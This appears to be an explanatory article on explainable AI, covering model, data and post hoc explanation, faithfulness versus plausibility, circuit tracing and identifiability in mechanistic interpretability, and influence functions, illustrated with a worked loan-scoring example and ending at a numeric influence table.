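# Model explainability, data explainability and post hoc explanation in explainable AI

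## Three questions about why a system gave an output

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that aims to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2023) traces the field to the expert systems of the early 1970s, programs that worked from rules supplied by human specialists. Engineers could explain an answer by having the program print its rules as sentences. The name XAI dates from 2004, when Van Lent and colleagues used it for a system that explained the actions of computer-controlled units in a simulation game. Interest revived in the 2010s with the spread of neural networks, which can contain billions of adjustable numbers that people learn little from reading one by one.

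*Explainable AI*, a set of university course slides (Pastor, 2024), reports that machine learning researchers do not agree on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean, and many writers use the two words interchangeably. Part of the reason is that "why did the system give this output?" can mean three different questions. Someone who asks it may want to know how the system computed the output, which data made it behave that way and why its builders chose that data, or what reasons support the output, in a form they can use. An answer to one of these questions can be good even when the answer to another is wrong.

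### A refused loan

An imaginary lender scores loan applications with a computer model and refuses one applicant. This example uses a model far simpler than a neural network so that every step is visible.

A model in this sense is a function that turns a description of a case into an output. Ali and colleagues write it as h(x) = y, where x is a list of input features (the facts about the case that go into the model) and y is the output. Suppose the lender's features are annual income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds, and the number of payments the applicant has missed in the past two years. The output is a score:

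score = 60 + (1 × income) − (0.5 × debt) − (8 × missed payments)

The lender approves anyone who scores 80 or more. This applicant earns £28,000, owes £16,000 and has missed one payment, so the score is 60 + 28 − 8 − 8 = 72, and the lender refuses.

The numbers 60, 1, 0.5 and 8 are the model's parameters. Nobody at the lender typed them in. A training procedure found them from the training data, a file of past loans that pairs each borrower's features with what happened afterwards (say, 100 for a loan that the borrower repaid and 0 for a default). Training searches a set H of candidate formulas for the one with the smallest average error on those records:

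h* = arg min over h in H of (1/n) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of past loans, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and outcome of loan i, and L is a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. A common choice is the squared difference, (h(x) − y)². After training, the parameters stay fixed and the lender enters the features of new applicants.

How did the model compute the score? For this lender, the answer is the sum above, which anyone can repeat by hand. Model explainability is the extent to which people can establish and understand how a model computed an output from an input. People can establish a computation without understanding it. If the lender switched to a neural network with a million parameters, it could still print every multiplication behind the score of 72, but the printout would not help the applicant understand how the model reached that score.

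Such simple formulas are closer to real practice in lending than elsewhere. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its guidance on AI decisions that lenders largely have to use transparent models because the standards for justifying credit decisions are strict. It also found banks and insurers that ran more opaque "challenger" models in the background for comparison but used interpretable ones for decisions about customers.

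Which past records shaped the model, and why did the lender use them? The formula shows that a missed payment subtracts 8 points, but not why it subtracts 8 rather than 3, because the model learned that number from the training data. Suppose the clerks at one branch recorded missed payments only for borrowers who later defaulted. Their records would make a missed payment seem a stronger sign of default than it is. If the lender deleted those records and retrained the model, the penalty might drop to 5, and the applicant's score would rise to 75 (assuming the other parameters didn't change). The bad records would then have lowered the score by 3 points, but the lender would have refused the loan even without them.

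A separate question is why the lender used those loans. It may have had digital files only from certain years. It had outcomes only for people it had lent to, so it didn't know how the people it turned away would have repaid. These reasons can't be calculated from the model's parameters. They have to come from whoever put the file together, or from the documentation they left. Data explainability covers both questions. It is the extent to which people can establish what data a model was trained on, why that data was chosen, and how it shaped the model's outputs.

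The applicant's form is input data, not training data. If she earns £38,000 and a clerk typed £28,000, her correct score is 82 and she should have had the loan. The only mistake is in the input, so even the most careful audit of the past loans would not find it.

What reasons can the lender give the applicant? In Pastor's slides, a typical explanation either says that the applicant's income is insufficient or unstable, or gives a counterfactual, a small change that would have produced a different result, such as another 10,000 of income. Both are post hoc explanations, which a separate method or the system itself produces after the model is trained, to account for the model or one of its outputs.

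With the imaginary lender, £8,000 more income, a clean payment record or clearing the whole debt would each have brought the score to exactly 80. All three are correct explanations of the same refusal, and the lender has to pick which to put in its letter. They are not equally useful to the applicant, because she can pay down a debt but can't undo a missed payment.

Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, retell the story of models built to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One learned rule assigned patients with asthma a lower risk. The rule made the computation clear, but did not explain why the training data showed this pattern. Doctors regarded asthmatic patients as high-risk and treated them aggressively, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to admit would have sent home the people who most needed care. Readers of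 the rule could see that something was wrong, but to identify the problem they needed to know how hospitals had produced the records.

### Convincing explanations and correct ones

Two easily confused standards for judging an explanation recur throughout the literature. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. The US standards institute NIST calls faithfulness "explanation accuracy" and distinguishes it from "decision accuracy", which is whether the output is correct.

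*Explainable AI*, an introduction by McNamara published by the data storage company NetApp, gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that a decision rested on income and debt when it actually rested on zip code. The explanation is convincing because everyone expects lenders to look at income and debt, but it is false, and an applicant who believed it might spend two years paying off a debt and then be refused again. The million-line printout has the opposite fault, since it is faithful but would not persuade anyone.

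*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it makes the model's prediction convincing, whether or not the prediction is correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. The paper treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because persuading people is a different aim from helping them find out what happened.

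Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many researchers conflate plausibility with faithfulness, which they call dangerous, and that most never state which standard their explanations should meet. They write that when an explanation's faithfulness has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. That seems right for lending, because a convincing false explanation gives an applicant no reason to keep asking, unlike an obviously useless one.

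Checking plausibility is fairly easy, since one can ask people whether an explanation convinces them. Checking faithfulness is easy only for models like the imaginary lender's, where anyone can rerun the sum with a different income and compare the results. For language models it remains an open problem, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Their results can also vary across tasks and models. Anyone who claims that an explanation is faithful therefore needs to say which test they used.

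### Where the division comes from

The split between data, model and post hoc explanation, under those names, comes from the survey by Ali and colleagues in *Information Fusion*. They examined 410 articles published between January 2016 and October 2022 and sorted the techniques along four "axes": data explainability, model explainability, post hoc explainability, and the assessment of explanations, which depends on the other three. For each axis except assessment, they listed questions that an explanation should answer. The table gives a few of these questions, with the version that the refused applicant or the lender's staff might ask.

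| Axis | Questions from Ali and colleagues | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Data explainability | "What sort of information do we have in the database?" "How is the information distributed?" | Which facts about past borrowers are on file? How many of them defaulted? |
| Model explainability | "How does the system carry out a certain action?" "What factors does the system take into account (or disregard) when making a decision?" | What steps lead from 28, 16 and 1 to a score of 72? Which answers on the form make no difference? |
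| Post hoc explainability | "What is the reason behind the model's prediction?" "What variables have the most influence on the user's decision?" | Why did this applicant fall short of 80? Did the debt matter more than the missed payment? |

Questions listed under different axes can overlap. Asking which factors the system takes into account is nearly the same as asking which variables have the most influence, yet the two questions are on different axes. They differ mostly in how one would answer them, the first by reading the model's structure and the second by probing a finished model from outside.

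The data list also has a gap. Its six questions cover a dataset's contents, its distribution, and whether it can be summarised or shrunk. They don't cover which past loans lowered this applicant's score or why the lender used those loans. Practitioners do ask the second question; McNamara's examples of what explainable data should cover include "Why was that data chosen?" Ali and colleagues come closest to this question when they discuss standard dataset descriptions, which record details such as how the data was collected.

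Their idea of model explainability is also narrower than the definition above. They describe its aim as creating models that are naturally more understandable, so it concerns how models are designed. The ICO uses a broader notion, internal explanation, which means making a system's parts and operations intelligible, and applies it to opaque models too. The broader notion is more useful to someone who faces a finished system and had no say in its design.

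Ali and colleagues argue that different people want different kinds of explanation. Data scientists and developers, they say, care less about post hoc explanations and gain more from knowing how the model works internally and how it uses the data. Domain experts and end users are more interested in why the system gave a particular result and which characteristics led to it. The survey cites no study where it makes this claim, so it is best read as a sensible guess about typical needs. The refused applicant partly fits this pattern, but if she suspects that the lender trained its model on bad records, she wants the kind of explanation the survey assigns to developers.

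The axes developed from an older division of methods by when they are used. At a machine learning conference in 2017, Kim and Doshi-Velez sorted methods by whether they are used before, during or after building a model, and warned that these categories are "not mutually exclusive". Towards Data Science's *The How of Explainable AI* (2019) called the stages pre-modelling explainability, explainable modelling and post-modelling explainability, and placed most XAI scientists in the post-modelling group. Pastor still teaches the same stages, and gives "post-hoc" as another name for the last.

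The stages and the axes largely overlap. Pastor's pre-modelling stage includes exploratory data analysis (summarising and plotting a dataset to see what is in it), the choice of understandable features, and dataset description and summarisation. Ali and colleagues' survey puts all of these under data explainability. In effect, the survey took a scheme based on when explanation happens and renamed two of its three stages after what is explained.

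The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation, based on what an affected person may want to know. A rationale explanation covers the "why" of a decision and a data explanation covers the "what". The other four cover responsibility, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The ICO wrote the guidance with the Alan Turing Institute and published it in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance*). The guidance sets out good practice but is not a statutory code (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, *Explaining AI in practice*).

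The ICO's types do not match the survey's axes. A rationale explanation covers how the model's components transform inputs into outputs and also translates those workings into everyday reasons, so for the refused applicant it would contain both the sum and the letter. A data explanation covers the applicant's own details as well as the data used to train and test the model, so it includes both the mistyped income and the badly kept branch records. Combining them helps someone who wants to challenge a decision and does not yet know where the fault lies, but it is less helpful for finding the fault, since checking the income means looking at the application form and checking the branch records means investigating the training file.

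Ali and colleagues named data explainability and model explainability after what is being explained, but post hoc explanation after when or how the explanation is produced, so a post hoc explanation can also be about the data or the model. For example, one of the methods that Kim and Doshi-Velez list for use after building a model finds the training images that most helped a classifier label a picture, so its explanation is about the training data. Likewise, if the lender's clerk copies 60 + 28 − 8 − 8 = 72 into the refusal letter, the letter is a post hoc explanation that gives the model's actual computation. Cases like these have led to the objection that post hoc explanation is not a third thing to explain. Readers therefore have to ask whether a post hoc explanation is about the computation, the training data, or only the pattern of outputs that a model gives for different inputs.

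## Model explainability: how the output was computed

An explanation of how a model computed an output is false if it describes steps other than those that produced the output, even if it predicts every output correctly. Suppose two calculators multiply whole numbers from 1 to 12. The first looks up each answer in a stored table of 144 entries. The second adds repeatedly, so it computes 7 × 8 by adding eight sevens. They always give the same answers, so nobody could tell them apart from their outputs, but the explanation "it added eight sevens" is true only of the second. Someone could find this out by opening them up. If she changed the stored entry for 7 × 8 to 57, the first calculator would display 57, while the second has no such entry to change.

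Trained networks can also give the same answers but compute them differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks trained to read a string of binary digits and track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. For each network, the paper identifies the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer, meaning that copying the group's activity from another input changed the output to match that input's answer more than 90% of the time. The group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

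### When the formula is the explanation

For some models, nobody has to open anything up. Suppose the imaginary lender switches to a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The inputs are annual income in thousands of pounds and years at the current address:

score = −3 + (0.05 × income) + (0.2 × years at address)

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

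An applicant earns £40,000 and has lived at her address for two years. Her income contributes 0.05 × 40 = 2 and her time at the address contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so her score is −3 + 2 + 0.4 = −0.6. Her probability is therefore 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 0.35. The lender approves applicants at 0.5 or above, so it refuses her.

Here the formula itself explains the output, because the lender's computer carried out these steps and no second method has to reconstruct them. Each parameter also means the same thing for every applicant. For example, an extra year at the address multiplies the estimated odds of repayment (the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default) by e^0.2, about 1.22, whatever the applicant earns. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, so this applicant would have qualified with an income of £52,000, or with five years at her address.

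Even this explanation could be false. If the system refused someone who earned £60,000 and had lived at her address for two years, it could not be running the printed formula, so the formula would not explain its decisions.

The credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason, as Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

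### Lipton's three levels of transparency

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean some understanding of how a model works. His paper is best known for dividing transparency into three levels: understanding the whole model, its individual parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

A model has **simulatability** if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan formula has it, but a linear formula with 10,000 inputs does not, even though it uses only multiplication and addition. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type, so Lipton denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. He thinks a deep enough decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

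Decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes/no questions, also show that simulatability can mean two things. If every path through a tree has 20 questions, a person can follow one applicant's path in a couple of minutes, but the tree can have more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to consider at once. Lipton suggests dividing simulatability into two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to get one output. An applicant who wants to understand one refusal needs only the path that led to it, whereas an auditor who wants to know how the lender treats everyone needs the whole tree.

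Researchers who want simulatable models limit their size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for instance, caps the depth of standard decision trees and searches for short mathematical expressions. Researchers have to measure whether people can simulate a given model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers. An earlier study measured how far people's estimates fell from a linear model's actual output. The 2020 paper reports that no specific protocol exists for this measurement, so a claim that a model is simulatable means little unless readers know who tried to simulate it and how.

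**Decomposability** requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a decision tree with a node described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A linear model with anonymised inputs is not decomposable, even if it is short enough to simulate. A loan applicant can multiply "variable 17" by 0.7, but learns nothing from doing so if the lender won't disclose what variable 17 is.

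Lipton warns against trusting intuitive readings of a model's weights too far. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who sees a positive weight can conclude that the model adds to a vaccinated person's risk score, but not that vaccines cause flu.

**Algorithmic transparency**, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. For linear models, researchers understand the shape of the error surface (how the error changes as the parameters change) and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. Modern neural networks lack this property, because nobody can guarantee in advance that the training procedure will work on a new problem. If the lender's model is algorithmically transparent, the lender knows that a second training run on the same records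 would produce the same formula, though the refused applicant still learns little about her own score.

Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to refer to how a model's parameters got their values. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) instead uses the term to mean understanding the procedure a model follows to generate its output. Its example is a k-nearest neighbours classifier, which finds the stored cases most similar to a new one and gives it the same label. This later meaning clearly falls under model explainability because it concerns how an output is computed.

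The three levels can also conflict. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, and so lose decomposability. Neural networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs that people can recognise. Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define the term. He adds that humans have none of the three levels of transparency.

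### Why a billion parameters explain nothing

A person reading one number per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to read all the parameters of a billion-parameter neural network.

Besides being long, a neural network's calculation is hard to interpret. In the loan formula, 0.2 multiplies a named quantity, years at address. In a neural network, most parameters multiply the activity of artificial neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Even a reader who spent 32 years going through the numbers would therefore not know what they stood for. In Lipton's terms, the network is neither simulatable nor decomposable.

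### Recovering the computation from a trained network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts and steps that people can follow. Anthropic published two companion papers on this in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial language model made by the company.

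One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data. The output is the same either way, as with the two calculators.

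**Find internal features.** A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and layers of neurons called MLPs, for multi-layer perceptrons, process the information at each position. Because the neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using a much larger set of units called features. Its training minimised

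Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + sparsity penalty

where y is the output of an MLP layer, ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it, and the sum runs over the layers. The penalty discourages the transcoder from using many features at once. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Researchers then read passages of text that activated a feature and gave it a label. For the Dallas prompt they found features for Texas, for capitals, and for saying "Austin".

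**Trace which features affect which.** The researchers built a "local replacement model" for this one prompt. It swaps the MLP neurons for the transcoder's features, adds correction terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and keeps the attention patterns fixed at the values they had in the original run. With those patterns fixed, the direct effect of feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

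effect of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The total input to feature t is the sum of these effects, including those from the prompt's tokens and the correction terms. So for one prompt, each feature's input has a formula similar to the loan formula, with other features in place of income and years at address.

Drawing every effect as an arrow gives an attribution graph, which can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. An algorithm removes the parts that contribute least to the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand. In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" group activated the "Texas" group, which together with the "capital" features led to "say Austin". The graph also directly connected "Dallas" to "Austin".

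The graph describes the replacement model, which may not work the way Haiku does, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, but the "say a capital" features barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku gave completions that were not capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features they had found in a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

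That swap is the best evidence that the model worked out the state and then recalled its capital. If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, replacing one state with another partway through the computation should not have produced the new state's capital. But those two steps are only part of what happened. According to Lindsey and colleagues, they coexist with a shortcut through the direct connections.

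*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) illustrates how swapping neurons' activity between inputs can reveal more than suppressing it alone. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. This result alone could not show whether the selected neurons held specific facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. When Yavuz replaced their activity with the values they took on questions about other capitals, the preference hardly changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all these questions, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried anything specific to one of them.

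Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since run a study like the Dallas one without a transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they worked with the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's output by adjusting those neurons. This makes it less likely that the two-step route is an artefact of Anthropic's replacement model, although the evidence comes from a different language model.

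Arora and colleagues also use a common numerical test for a circuit, which is a small set of components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. They keep the circuit running, set everything outside it to its average activity, and calculate

circuit faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, for example "are" over "is" after a plural subject, and "none" means that every component is at its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for "none" and 3.6 for the circuit alone, the circuit scores 0.9. On such grammar tasks, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score. This "faithfulness" is narrower than the faithfulness of an explanation, because it only measures how well a set of components reproduces the output. Even if the set scores 1, a description of what its components do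 could be wrong.

### How much of a model this explains

Lindsey and colleagues say their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is difficult to quantify, and it depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. They also write that even the published cases, which are successes, capture only a small fraction of Haiku's mechanisms, so the figure doesn't mean that researchers understand a quarter of what the model does.

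Some of the loss comes from the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues report that the transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. On prompts that a smaller 18-layer model completed correctly but without high confidence, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. Correcting the errors for a given prompt makes the outputs match but does not guarantee that the mechanisms do. The correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature was 0.72. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably accurate one layer later but much less accurate over many layers.

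Other failures come from what the method leaves out. It holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one part of the text over another. When asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options, the model answered "(B)". The graph traced this answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, which is the step a reader would most want explained. When the model was given a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words consisted of correction terms, which nobody can interpret.

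Reading the graphs also takes skill and time. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand one graph broadly, before any follow-up tests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, point out that all earlier circuit tracing relied on people interpreting features case by case. Their automated system groups features, describes them and scores the descriptions. It recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that people had already analysed, which is a sensible first test, though a task that nobody had analysed would be a harder one.

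*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits a network's own weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original, instead of using a replacement model. Only a few pieces should be necessary on any given input. To test this, the researchers remove the supposedly unnecessary pieces in whatever combinations disrupt the output most, and check whether the output stays about the same. Because the pieces come from the model's real parameters, researchers can edit them directly, and the team rewrote by hand the part of a model involved in predicting emotions. But that model had only 67 million parameters in four layers, less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

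Nobody seems to have published a figure comparable to "a quarter" for a 2026 frontier model. The closest evidence is from a lightweight model released in 2024, and the newer methods have mostly worked on much smaller models. These results don't support claims that researchers can now read how the most capable systems reach their answers.

### When several explanations pass the same tests

Even a successful explanation may not be the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tests used in mechanistic interpretability guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions fix its parameters uniquely, and they applied this term to explanations. If two incompatible explanations pass every test, researchers can't use the tests to determine which one describes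 the steps that produced the output.

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to compute "A or B" and "A and B" and output 1 when only the first holds. Another is to compute "A without B" and "B without A" and output 1 when either holds. Both produce the same results through different intermediate steps. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly, then tried two standard research strategies on it.

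The circuit-first strategy tested each possible part of the network in isolation and found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR without error. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity, giving 45,543 explanations in all.

In the algorithm-first strategy, the researchers started with a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate values. They tested each candidate location by replacing the neurons' activity with values from another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The Texas and California swap is the same kind of test. The researchers tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect-scoring ways to place the intermediate values in neurons, including some for each algorithm.

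The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which gives some reason to hope that large models trained on many tasks have fewer competing explanations. The researchers could not count every circuit in larger networks, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers alone of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

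These are all toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why. Yavuz partly tested this. He started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". He wanted to know how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary.

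He wrote similar two-step questions for three open models with between one and two billion parameters. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on the question's first step (for example, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This switched the model's preference to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the preference alone. Such pairs appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been unsure of its answer and in 4 of the 13 where it had been confident, but he chose the cut-off between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

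This is weaker than the XOR result, because two groups of neurons that can each push a model towards "Simba" are not two incompatible explanations of how it originally arrived at "Scar". The experiment still undermines claims such as "these 12 neurons are the mechanism", since fewer neurons are often enough and different ones sometimes work.

The choice of unit also affects how stable and task-specific a circuit is. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP layers, stay much the same across inputs but also look alike for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but change from one input to the next. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a similar instability when researchers use different examples of the same concept, and proposes stability guarantees as a remedy.

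### Replies to the objection

Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss several replies. A pragmatist can say that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the model. For example, an engineer who wants to stop a model from giving a certain answer may not care which of two circuits she disables, if both work. But this reply leaves the original question unanswered, because someone who asks how a system reached a decision about her wants to know which steps took place, not just that any of these 45,543 accounts would predict the same output.

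Another reply is that explanations at different levels of detail can all be true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction and therefore can't be unique. This is correct, and it isn't a problem, because explanations at different levels can be compatible. "The lender weighed her income against her time at the address" and "the computer added −3, 2 and 0.4" describe the same event. But differences in level don't account for the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the level of description in advance and counted only explanations that conflicted at that level.

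One could also prefer the simplest circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question why an explanation should be rejected merely for having one more node. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which also suggests a better remedy, illustrates the difficulty with a small example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either component still gives the right output when the other is switched off. So the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and choosing the smallest leaves a tie between {A} and {B}.

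When X is 0 and we set B to 1 by hand, the real output becomes 1. The circuit {A} predicts that it will stay 0, because {A} doesn't include B. The circuit {B} fails in the same way when we set A to 1. Only {A, B} predicts both changes, so the richer test selects only the circuit that includes both routes.

This seems the most promising answer. Many explanations that appear to compete may each describe part of a model that does the same thing in more than one way, as Haiku did with its two-step route and its shortcut from Dallas to Austin. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work on a Llama 2 model in which several parallel pathways produced the answer at the same time. In such a model, an explanation that names one pathway is incomplete, and finding a second pathway adds to it without refuting it. Still, more interventions don't guarantee a single explanation. The algorithm-first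 search on the XOR network already used them, and two different algorithms passed. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules under which an explanation must also account for the components it leaves out.

Circuits with different structures may still carry out the same computation, in which case their differences are superficial. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such circuits when they varied the inputs for a fixed task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) discusses their study, but measures how its own circuits function and concludes that they are not interchangeable. It varies seven analytic choices that a competent researcher could defend, and follows the consequences through to a statement meant for a regulator. According to its subtitle, circuit-level evidence "does not survive" such variation. A company that gives a regulator a single circuit as its account of a decision should therefore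 also report how the circuit changes under other reasonable choices.

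## Which training data shaped an output

A complete record of a model's calculation does not explain how its parameters got their values. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a prediction would change if a particular training example had been missing. In this sense, training data shaped an output if the output would have been different without it.

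For example, the imaginary lender's badly kept branch records shaped the first applicant's score but not the refusal. So a claim that certain data shaped an output is incomplete unless it specifies which output.

Training data attribution means estimating how removing or reweighting a training example would change a model's output. Reweighting an example could mean, for instance, making errors on it count half as much during training.

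Finding the training examples that shaped an output is different from finding those that most resemble the input. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and found a training image labelled 7 that made the model less confident that a test image was a 7. The two images had the same label, but the model treated them as very different. A search for the most similar images doesn't find this kind of harmful effect.

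It also differs from finding the output's words in the training data. If a language model writes that Paris is the capital of France, its training data probably contain that sentence many times, and deleting one copy would almost certainly not change the output.

### Leave-one-out retraining and influence functions

The direct way to measure an example's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training the model again and comparing the outputs. Doing this for every example in a dataset of 55,000 images takes 55,000 training runs.

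Koh and Liang avoided the retraining with influence functions, a technique from statistics. They calculated what would happen if an example counted very slightly less, then extrapolated to removing it completely. The estimated change in the loss on a test case is

change from removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The symbols mean the following:

- z is the training example to remove, z_test is the case whose output needs explaining, and n is the number of training examples.
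- θ̂ is the list of trained parameters.
- L(z, θ̂) is the loss (prediction error) on z.
- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of that loss. It has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly.
- H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how steeply that loss climbs as the parameters move away from θ̂, and so how firmly the training data hold them in place. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
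- ᵀ turns the first gradient on its side, so that the multiplication yields a single number.

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the pull that z exerts on the parameters. H⁻¹ converts this into the distance the parameters would move if z disappeared, and the first gradient converts that distance into a change in the loss on the test case. A positive result means that the model would do worse on the test case without z. (Koh and Liang's own score describes adding weight to z, so it has the opposite sign and leaves out the 1/n.)

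Calculating this exactly takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, where p is the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, the second term alone is 10¹⁸. Koh and Liang therefore used approximations that don't require building H in full.

### An example with four numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for every case. Its training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, and its loss is the squared difference between θ and each number. The mean, 6, minimises the average loss. Deleting 12 leaves 2, 4 and 6, whose mean is 4, so the actual change in θ is −2.

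The influence estimate uses the gradient of the loss on 12. That loss is (θ − 12)², so its gradient at θ = 6 is 2 × (6 − 12) = −12. The second derivative of the average loss is 2, so H⁻¹ is ½. The estimated change in θ is therefore ¼ × ½ × (−12) = −1.5. The model's output is θ itself, so the estimated change in the output is also −1.5.

| Deleted number | Mean of the rest | Real change | Influence estimate |
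|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.33 | +1.33 | +1 |
| 4 | 6.67 | +0.67 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | −2 | −1.5 |

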